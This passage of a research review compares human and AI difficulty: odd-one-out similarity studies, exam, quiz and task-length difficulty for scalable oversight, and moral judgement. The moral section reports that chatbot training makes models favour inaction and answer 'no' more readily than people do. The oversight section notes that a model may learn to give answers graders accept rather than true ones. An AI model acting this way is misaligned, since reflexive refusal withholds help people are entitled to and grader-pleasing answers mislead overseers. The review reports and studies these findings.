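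These networks had no built-in core knowledge, so their success weakens the case that a learner needs it to recognise everyday objects. Their success is less informative about the BabyVision tasks, because nobody tested the networks on tracing a line through a crossing or counting hidden blocks.

*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 hours of video from young children's head cameras. Networks trained on more of this video were better at recognising objects and estimating depth, but still worse than networks trained on curated collections of photographs. A six-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 26,000 hours of visual experience, more than fifty times as much as the dataset contains. The shortfall could therefore be due to too little video, but it could also mean that children have better inductive biases or learn a lot from acting.

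Head-camera video can't separate these explanations, partly because it already reflects the child's choices about where to look. A baby who wants to know what is behind a box leans over to look, and the camera records what is there. A network trained on the video gets the same view without having sought it, and it can't choose to look behind the next box.

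## Everyday object concepts measured by odd-one-out choices

What a learner finds hard is only indirect evidence about its concepts. Psychologists study concepts more directly by asking which things seem alike. Someone who groups a penguin with a sparrow organises animals differently from someone who groups it with a seal, even if both can name all three. Representational alignment is the degree to which two learners treat the same pairs of things as similar. It concerns concepts rather than goals, so a system could organise the world just as people do and still pursue aims they reject.

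### From choices to a map of concepts

The usual test shows three objects and asks which is the odd one out, much like the geometry test that the Mundurukú took. Martin Hebart and colleagues used it to build a very large dataset, THINGS. It covers 1,854 kinds of object, and 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about photographs of them. The method has four steps:

1. Each choice gives one comparison. A person who picks the starfish from a fox, a cat and a starfish has treated the fox and the cat as the most similar pair.
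2. A program gives every object a list of numbers, random at first. It calculates the similarity S of two objects by multiplying the matching numbers in their lists and adding up the results.
3. The program turns the similarities into probabilities and adjusts the lists to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For objects i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

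$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

4. Researchers show a network the same photographs and calculate similarities from its internal activity. They then count how often its odd one out matches the human choice, or compare the two sets of similarities as a whole.

Similar objects have similar finished lists. People judged less than half a percent of the about one billion possible triplets, but the lists also predict choices for the rest. Hebart and colleagues' lists cover 49 features, most of them easy to interpret, such as how metallic or food-related an object is. Demircan and colleagues took the rules for their dinosaur task from these features.

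Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the fox, the cat and the starfish as a case where people and networks disagree. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, because they pay more attention to background colour and texture. Here is how that could happen, with made-up similarities:

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | People: similarity | People: probability | Network: similarity | Network: probability |
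|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 3 | 86% | 1 | 24% |
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 0.5 | 7% | 2 | 67% |
| Cat and starfish | Fox | 0.5 | 7% | 0 | 9% |

For people, e³ is about 20.1 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so the starfish gets 20.1 out of 23.4, or 86 percent. Adding 5 to all three similarities wouldn't change this percentage, because the task only measures which pairs are more alike than others.

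People often disagree about the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues took 1,000 of the triplets, asked 25 people about each one, and found that even a perfect predictor would match only about 67 percent of individual choices. Guessing would match 33 percent, so a network's score is best judged on a scale from 33 to 67 percent.

### Vision networks in 2022

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used this test on a wide range of vision networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. Among networks trained on ImageNet, larger ones were no closer to people than smaller ones, and accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects was almost uncorrelated with how well a network's similarities matched people's (r = 0.099). The training objective affected this match, while architecture had little effect. Networks trained on captioned pictures or on larger, more varied collections were closer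 to people.

Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs chosen to suit human interests and produce more human-like perception, matched people's odd-one-out choices less closely than networks trained on ImageNet. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that this is because EcoSet has fewer categories (565, compared with ImageNet's 1,000). The number of distinctions a network has to learn apparently matters more than how natural its pictures are.

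The researchers then used part of the human data to fit a linear transformation that gives some features of each network's activity more weight and others less. On objects left out of the fitting, the best networks matched 60 to 61.5 percent of human choices. Much of what people rely on was therefore already present in these networks, but with the wrong weight. Networks trained on 400 million pictures did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

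The networks captured food and animals well but did poorly on royal and sports-related objects, especially the networks trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne don't look alike, and people link them because they know about kings. Royalty and sports also matter less to people's choices overall, so the networks were best at the concepts people use most.

### Language models in 2025

Networks that learn mainly from text can take a version of the same test. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models the names of 128 THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third, for instance whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. The researchers built a map from each model's answers, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human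 map as closely as possible. They measured how much of the variation in the human map the fitted map explained.

The strongest predictor of a human-like map was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Models with wider internal layers and models that accept longer inputs also scored higher. Model size and the amount of training text both correlated with the score (r = 0.45 and 0.33), but neither improved the prediction once the analysis included the other properties. Training on images as well as text had no benefit, though few of the models had this training.

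Instruction tuning may change a model's concepts, or it may only help the model express them. A model that follows instructions poorly gives noisy answers, which make its map look less human even if its concepts are the same. The scores correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of instruction following, so part of the effect may come from better expression. The inputs also differed, since the people judged photographs and the models read words.

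### What different networks have in common

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that networks will agree with one another as well as with people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 vision networks and 22,248 photographs in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They broke down each network's similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions, each of which records how strongly every photograph shows some property. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other networks.

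People then looked at the photographs that scored highest on a sample of dimensions. They recognised a meaning, such as animals or food, in 80 percent of the most widely shared dimensions, sometimes combined with a common appearance, but could name no pattern in 78 percent of the least shared. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better than the other half, at 42 percent compared with 37. These results are more favourable than those in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), which examined a few networks and found that their dimensions were mostly visual.

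The agreement among networks is only partial. On a scale where 1 means that every network has the dimension, the highest score was 0.54, and unshared dimensions contributed just as much to a network's similarities as shared ones. The training task also mattered, as critics of the hypothesis would expect. Among networks with the same architecture and training pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from pictures. Mahner and colleagues add that most available networks were built for tasks people find useful, which may make them more alike than networks in general.

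### Retraining networks on human judgements

Existing networks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what a more human-like map does for a network. Changing the map directly is a better test. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025.

THINGS has too few pictures for direct retraining. As Lampinen and Greff explain, a powerful network soon fits itself too closely to them and forgets many of its other skills. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) had already found a trade-off between matching people and remaining useful for other tasks. The researchers got around this in three steps:

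1. They took a network trained on captioned pictures, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a linear transformation of its output to the human choices, including how divided people were. This raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 44 to 62 percent. They called this network the teacher.
2. They sorted over a million ImageNet photographs into clusters on the teacher's map and drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied probabilities for the odd one out.
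3. They retrained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the original values.

If p is the teacher's probability for each option and q the student's, the training reduces the mismatch

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

D is about 0.90 when p is the people's probabilities from the starfish example and q is the network's. D is zero when p and q match.

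Retraining rearranged the students' maps to follow the hierarchy of human categories. Two dogs moved closer together, a dog and an owl moved somewhat closer, and an owl and a truck moved apart. One network that had placed lizards near plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background placed them near other animals after retraining.

To test the students, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often each network agreed with the majority, in percent. The first three rows show versions of one transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

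| | Three different categories | All from one category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| Retrained, teacher not fitted to human choices | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 |
| Retrained, teacher fitted to human choices | 67.7 | 60.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not retrained | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| One person | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The original network was good at telling categories apart but close to guessing about how different categories relate. Retraining helped most with these relationships. (A network can beat the human figure because it only has to predict the majority's choice, and individuals often choose differently.) About two-thirds of this network's gain on different categories came from copying a stronger network, the teacher, without using human choices. But human choices mattered for DINOv2, a network trained without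 labels. Copying a teacher that hadn't been fitted to those choices lowered DINOv2's agreement from 57 to 49 percent, while copying the fitted teacher raised it to 69 percent.

Without such retraining, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from 2025, came close to the human figure on two of the three kinds of triplet and slightly exceeded it on the third. Researchers are now training multimodal models on the task too. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), the training examples contain a description of each object and reasoning about its features, followed by the choice of the odd one out.

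### Does a closer map make learning more human?

The retrained networks learned better from few examples. With a single labelled picture per category, they beat the original networks in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a set of cat and dog breeds. They also did better when the training and test pictures came from different subtypes, such as Dalmatians for training and poodles for testing. The new maps may explain why, since a learner that places lizards near fruit will generalise badly if a lizard is its only example of an animal.

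The retrained networks learn faster, but no people took these tests, so the results don't show whether the same categories are now hard to learn for the networks and for people. Response times are some evidence that they might be. Before retraining, a network's uncertainty about triplets from three different categories had almost no relation to how long people took over them. Afterwards, the rank correlation was between about 0.4 and 0.5. The triplets that were hard for the networks had therefore become more like those that were hard for people. However, the networks had been trained to imitate this same kind of judgement, and the correlation concerns how hard the judgements are to make, not how hard the categories are to learn.

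Demircan and colleagues tested learning more directly. They measured how well networks that other researchers had made more human-like predicted people's choices while those people learned a new category or reward rule. The networks had been modified by three methods, one of them an earlier method based on the THINGS choices. Two of the methods improved the networks' own accuracy on average, but none consistently improved their predictions of people's choices. Across all the networks, the odd-one-out score correlated only moderately with success at predicting people (0.54, or 0.61 after a linear transformation), even though the learning tasks used THINGS pictures and rules derived from the same human choices. The review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) likewise concludes that closer alignment does not always bring better performance or more human behaviour.

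This is the strongest evidence that two learners can have similar maps and still learn differently. The mathematics of simple learners helps to explain how. After seeing examples x₁ to xₙ, a linear classifier like the one in Demircan and colleagues' category task scores a new object x by

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, S(x, x_i)$$

apart from a constant. The weights αᵢ depend only on the examples' labels and their similarities to one another. Two such learners with exactly the same similarities would therefore find every category equally hard. If they don't, either they learn by different procedures, as people and networks probably do, or their similarities differ in ways the test missed. For example, two learners could agree on nearly every triplet even if only one of them encodes which mushrooms are poisonous. That learner would find it much easier to learn which mushrooms to avoid.

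Learners with very different maps can also learn equally well. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between human alignment and learning from few examples. The models closest to people and those furthest from them both learned well, and the ones in between did worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for learning from limited data but not necessary. They measured how well models learn overall, so the most and least human-like models may still find different categories hard. There is weaker evidence that learners can share an order of difficulty without sharing a map. Rubruck and colleagues' tiny networks learned simple rules about bees before the exceptions, as people did, but nobody compared the networks' maps with people's.

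### What similarity leaves out

A similarity score is a single number for a pair of objects, but people compare objects differently depending on their purpose. A kitchen knife belongs with a spoon when someone is laying the table and with a saw when someone needs to cut a rope. Demircan and colleagues give the example of an apple, which people can judge by its taste, the environmental impact of growing it or its place in mythology. A learner with one fixed set of similarity scores may match people's average choices without being able to switch between these ways of comparing objects.

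A map also contains little information about how things affect one another. It can place matches near candles and curtains near carpets without encoding that a match can set curtains on fire. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not account for context or more complex relations, and that people's own representations may vary between individuals and cultures. Studdiford and colleagues suggest also observing how models use knowledge in open-ended reasoning.

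THINGS contains only objects that people can photograph. Yudkowsky would expect people and AI systems to agree most easily on such physical objects. High scores on foxes and trucks are weak evidence that a model shares people's concepts of promises or consent, though researchers have also used similarity spaces to learn how people score the morality of actions.

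## Exam questions and work tasks ranked by human and by model difficulty

People can supervise an AI system reliably only on questions whose answers they can check, and checking is often hard even for experts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that people who have a PhD or are studying for one can get up to 40 percent of some specialised physics questions wrong. Scalable oversight is the problem of training models on work that people struggle to judge. One hope is that models trained on easy examples, which people can label correctly, will also do well on hard ones.

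Oversight also depends on where models make mistakes. Young children solved some visual puzzles that the models of early 2026 did not, so a supervisor who checked only the answers to questions that people find hard would miss those mistakes. Exam questions and office work are closer to what people use language models for. The evidence about them mostly concerns how hard tasks are to do, not how hard they are to learn, because it comes from people and models that have already had most of their training.

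### Guessing what students find hard

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 language models to estimate how hard exam questions were for students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the two parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test. The true difficulties came from the results of real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students for each medical question. The models saw each question with its correct answer.

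The researchers compared the two orders of difficulty using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all models and exams was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. On SAT mathematics, GPT-5 scored 0.25 and the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.40. The models' difficulty estimates fell in a narrow range and were mostly too low, which means the models overestimated the students. The models also agreed more with one another than with the students' results. No teachers made the same estimates, so it isn't clear whether people would have done better.

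Asking a model to play a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects on its estimates, but averaging its estimates over all these roles raised the overall correlation to 0.35 and GPT-5's to 0.47. Li and colleagues think averaging helped by removing noise, rather than because the models really imagined different students.

Asking the models to play a weak student also typically changed their accuracy on the questions by less than one percentage point, and GPT-4o's score on the medical questions rose from 95.2 to 96 percent. However, the prompts hardly described what a weak student is like and included no examples of real students' mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such examples might help.

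Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict their own errors. They calculated how often a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the models averaged 56 percent. GPT-5 did best, averaging 67 percent. They conclude that models lack insight into their own limits.

That conclusion is too strong, because the models rated how hard the questions were for students, and could see the answers when they did. A model could correctly predict that it would do badly on a certain kind of question and still rate it as easy for a medical student. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested self-prediction more directly in 2022, and found that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right.

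### How item response theory ranks questions

Li and colleagues also ranked the questions by how hard they were for the models to answer. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that test-taker m answers question i correctly is

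$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\beta_i)}}$$

where θₘ is the test-taker's ability and βᵢ the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent, of answering a question with a difficulty of 2. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain who got which questions right. Frank's analysis of children's first words has the same form, with words in place of questions.

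The Rasch model assumes that all test-takers share one order of difficulty. Analyzing people and language models together would therefore hide any difference in which questions each group finds hard. Li and colleagues avoided this by estimating difficulty from the 21 models alone and then comparing those estimates with the difficulties for students. The table shows the rank correlations with student difficulty, and how many of the third of the questions that students found hardest were easy for the models.

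| Exam | Questions | Correlation: models' estimates (average) | Correlation: models' own difficulty | Hard for students but solved by over 90% of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The low correlation on the medical exam doesn't show that models and people find different medical questions hard. On three-quarters of the questions, more than 90 percent of the models answered correctly, so it's hard to rank those questions by how difficult models find them. A fair comparison needs questions hard enough that the models get many of them wrong.

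On these exams, most models rarely failed questions that students found easy, which are the errors that would worry a supervisor most. They failed between 0 and 1.3 percent of the easiest third of questions, depending on the exam. The mismatch between human and model difficulty came from questions that students found hard and the models found easy. But exams are a favourable case for models, because textbooks and practice tests cover their subjects thoroughly.

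### Quiz questions for beginners and experts

Quizzes also cover subjects that textbooks leave out. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, collected 8,640 French questions on 288 topics from a public quiz site. Each has four possible answers, and the site labels it as beginner, confirmed or expert. Thirty open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, correctly answered an average of 60 percent of beginner questions, 52 percent of confirmed ones and 48 percent of expert ones. Averaged over all topics, the questions that people had labeled as harder were also harder for the models.

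The pattern was different on unfamiliar topics. Mosolova and Seddah gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics on which the models did best and the six on which they did worst. The models did better than the people on the first six and worse on the others. On the models' worst topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing at every difficulty level.

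Mosolova and Seddah suggest that difficulty for a model may depend on how densely its training data covers a topic. The results by subject fit this. Models did best on history and geography, which encyclopedias cover well, and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. They also did worse on questions about recent decades. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly answered one about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant.

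The second example doesn't fit as well, because there is a lot of text about *The Hunger Games*, and the bird on the pin gives the third book its title. Some of the errors may come from the format. The researchers took whichever of the four answers a model assigned the highest probability, so the models had no chance to reason. Mosolova and Seddah estimated how rare the topics are by counting how often the topics' keywords occur in one model's training text. Comparing such counts with accuracy on each topic would test their suggestion directly.

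The contrast with people is also less striking than it looks. If models average close to 25 percent on a topic, they can't do much worse on its expert questions than on its beginner ones. Mosolova and Seddah picked the topics because the models did badly on them, so a nearly flat result was likely. A fairer comparison would test people on topics they know nothing about, such as a film series they had never heard of, where they would probably also guess at every level. Mosolova and Seddah call their comparison with five people a pilot.

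The result still matters for oversight. A person who can answer an expert question about a film can usually answer a beginner question about it too, so a supervisor can use the difficulty labels to predict which questions that person will get right. Whether a model answers correctly may depend more on the question's topic than on its label.

### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

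Hase and colleagues tested whether models can apply what they learn from easy questions to hard ones. They gave models either easy or hard examples, then tested all of them on hard questions. The questions covered school science, college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems and general knowledge. The researchers used six human measures of hardness, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and one measure based on how well models learned the questions.

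Their main score compares the benefit of easy examples with that of hard ones. If A is accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or none, then

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

If a model scores 50 percent without examples, 60 percent with hard examples and 58 percent with easy ones, the easy examples give 80 percent of the improvement that the hard ones do. For Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights, the figure was usually 70 to 100 percent. In a test with Mixtral, another open model, accuracy on college questions stayed between 52.8 and 55.3 percent whether the ten examples in the prompt came from college, high school, eighth grade or third grade.

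Easy examples can even be the better choice. If hard examples cost twice as much to label, spending a fixed budget on easy examples usually gave better results on hard questions. Easy examples could also give better results when people mislabelled 10 percent of them and 20 percent of the hard ones. But some examples may be too easy. In one comparison on college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples only 57 percent.

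In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model to the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to rank the questions by difficulty for models. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the others. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap grew. Sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) had also found that training helps most when the training and test questions are similarly difficult.

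Training on hard questions didn't reliably help models with easy ones. Kordi and colleagues found that models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones on one reasoning benchmark. They warn that a high score on very hard problems doesn't guarantee good results on simple ones.

The two studies differ mainly in how they define "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures had little relation to difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models on one mathematics benchmark. On a benchmark of university-level questions, the correlation for answer length was −0.28. Hase and colleagues had found a similarly weak relation on school science questions, where their model-based measure never correlated above 0.14 with a human one.

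If human labels are a poor measure of difficulty for models, many questions that people call easy will be hard for models. Training on questions labelled easy then covers most of the models' range of difficulty, so good results on questions that people call hard are to be expected. Kordi and colleagues give this as one reason why earlier studies may have overestimated generalisation from easy to hard questions.

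The human measures in both studies are also rough. School grade and answer length aren't the same as how often people get a question wrong, and Hase and colleagues found that the measures often disagreed with one another. Llama 2's accuracy still fell as questions became harder by each human measure, so the measures can separate broad groups of easier and harder questions, even though they predict individual questions poorly.

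Another weakness is that Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and left out the results for training and testing on the same group. If training on easy questions brought only a small gain on the hardest ones, training on hard questions might not have helped much either. On the school science benchmark, training on one group rarely improved results on any other. The drop in performance as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widens is better evidence that difficulty matters, because it comes from comparing different training groups on the same test questions.

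The human division into easy and hard matters more for oversight than the model's, because it determines which examples people can label. The evidence from Hase and colleagues on that division is encouraging, but it mostly concerns bringing out knowledge that models already have, since ten third-grade questions can't teach college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples prompt a model to answer according to what it represents as true, though they didn't test this by looking inside the models. Judging by the accuracy figures, even hard examples improved one 13-billion-weight model's results on college questions by less than two points.

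The tests also can't show whether a model has learned to give the true answer or the answer a human grader would accept. Examples of avoiding harm have a similar ambiguity. The two rules give different answers only where human graders are wrong, which is where scalable oversight matters most, but people had already labelled even the hard test questions, presumably correctly in most cases.

### How long a task takes people

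The strongest evidence that people and models find the same things hard comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. The 170 tasks ranged from software actions that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take hours.

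Models succeeded much less often on tasks that took people longer. In METR's original analysis, the logarithm of human time explained about 83 percent of the variation in models' success rates. This relationship is much stronger than any of the correlations for exam questions.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method can be written as

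$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where t is the human time and α depends on the model. This is item response theory with human time standing in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results as well as its human time, and then plotted it against human time. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

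METR's tasks vary widely in length, while most exam questions take people a minute or two. This may help to reconcile METR's results with those for exams, because human difficulty may predict model difficulty well when tasks differ greatly and poorly when they are similar.

A task can also be long without being hard. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task, as Bie and colleagues found for some models' carries in addition. If longer tasks simply have more steps, the model will fail at them more often, even if no single step is hard for people. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete a two-hour task 25 percent of the time and a four-hour task about 6 percent. In that case, METR's relationship would be little evidence of whether models share people's concepts.

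But random slips can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. The figure would be about 60 percent if only the system's overall ability and how long the task takes people mattered. Each system therefore has its own strengths and weaknesses, which the time people take doesn't capture.

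How well human time predicts a model's success also depends on which tasks researchers choose. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers, for example, takes a person far longer than multiplying two three-digit ones, but a pocket calculator does both equally well as long as the result fits on its display. When METR repeated its analysis on questions about videos, it found only a weak correlation between human time and models' success. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

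METR doesn't claim that its results apply to all work. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike much real work. When it updated the tasks in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing them and that the update had slightly changed what the time horizon measures.

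The human times are uncertain too. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons more than twice or less than half as long. But the rate at which the horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

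METR published its latest results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly improving at skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

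Models did worse on the tasks in the update that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check the answer. Fixing a bug and choosing a research direction might each take a person a day, but only the bug fix comes with a test that a model can practise against thousands of times.

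## Moral judgements as something to be learned

No program can check whether someone ought to break a promise, so models learn about right and wrong from what people write and from how people rate the models' answers. A model could learn to predict what people will judge right or wrong. It could also learn to apply the distinctions behind those judgements, such as the one between an accident and an attack, to cases unlike any in its training data. And those distinctions could come to guide what it does, even when ignoring them would get it a higher reward.

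A learner can have some of these abilities without the rest. A con artist, for example, has to predict accurately what other people will consider honest, but isn't guided by honesty.

Most research measures prediction. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers and found that most test whether models match human verdicts on carefully chosen cases. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of success "moral performance". It reserves "moral competence" for models that reach appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, which is close to applying the distinctions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which sounds more like being guided by them.

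### Agreement with people's ratings

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with the average ratings people had given in an earlier study. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did. On average, though, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the widest gap for loyalty.

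How well a model predicts moral judgements depends on whose judgements they are. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with moral surveys from many countries. On one set of surveys, a Gemma model agreed well with local views in many countries, while some large Llama models had correlations near or below zero. On another set, no model did well in every country.

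High agreement can also come from familiarity with the test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios that people and models had rated almost identically. People rated many of the new versions differently, so their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.54. The ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less. In an invented example, "returning a stolen wallet to the owner" and "returning a stolen wallet to the thief" share most of their words, so a learner that relies on wording will rate them alike. These models could predict verdicts on the published scenarios but were worse at applying the distinctions behind them.

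The models in that experiment are old. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that today's systems probably reason about morality better than the median person, and advises readers to try the strongest ones with reasoning turned on. This is an opinion rather than an experimental result, but the rewording test could well give a different result on such a model.

People and models can reach the same moral verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons from both on 500 cases in five areas of morality. Models often agreed with the majority verdict but gave different weight than people did to grounds such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and justice. If one judge condemns a lie because it hurts someone and another because it breaks a promise, they will disagree about a broken promise that hurts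 nobody. However, stated reasons are imperfect evidence of how either people or models reach their verdicts.

A related worry is that a model may not distinguish moral goodness from other kinds. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. Its human participants rated the morality of actions and the grammaticality of sentences on the same scale, from −10 to +10. A model that conflated the two might rate a kind act as less moral because its description was ungrammatical.

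### Inaction and the word "no"

People tend to judge causing harm more harshly than allowing equal harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger version of it in models. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, their first study gave 13 dilemmas, including whether to report unethical practices, to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

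404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some figures for questions about helping others. One question is about a person who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant changing nothing.

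This bias may come from chatbot training rather than from reading large amounts of text. Cheung and colleagues' last study, as Dolan describes it, compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with ordinary chatbot training had a strong bias towards inaction. The pretrained version did not, and neither did one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training is meant to make the model's answers more acceptable to people, but here it had apparently introduced a preference that people show less strongly. This comparison covers only one family of models.

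Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *OMIT the Action*, with 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will end the deer's suffering only if the driver says so, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is "Will you stop your friend?" Answering "no" keeps the deer alive in the first version but lets it die in the second, so a model that answers "no" both times has no consistent view on whether the deer should be killed.

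The eight models did this in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. In all three families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model did it less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 percent with 8 billion weights to 11 percent with 70 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, chose to act in both versions of 23 percent of the dilemmas, which is just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues selected these dilemmas because a model gave different answers to them when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was 30 percent on the selected dilemmas and about 12 percent on the rest. No people took the test, so we can't tell from the results whether models are more biased than people.

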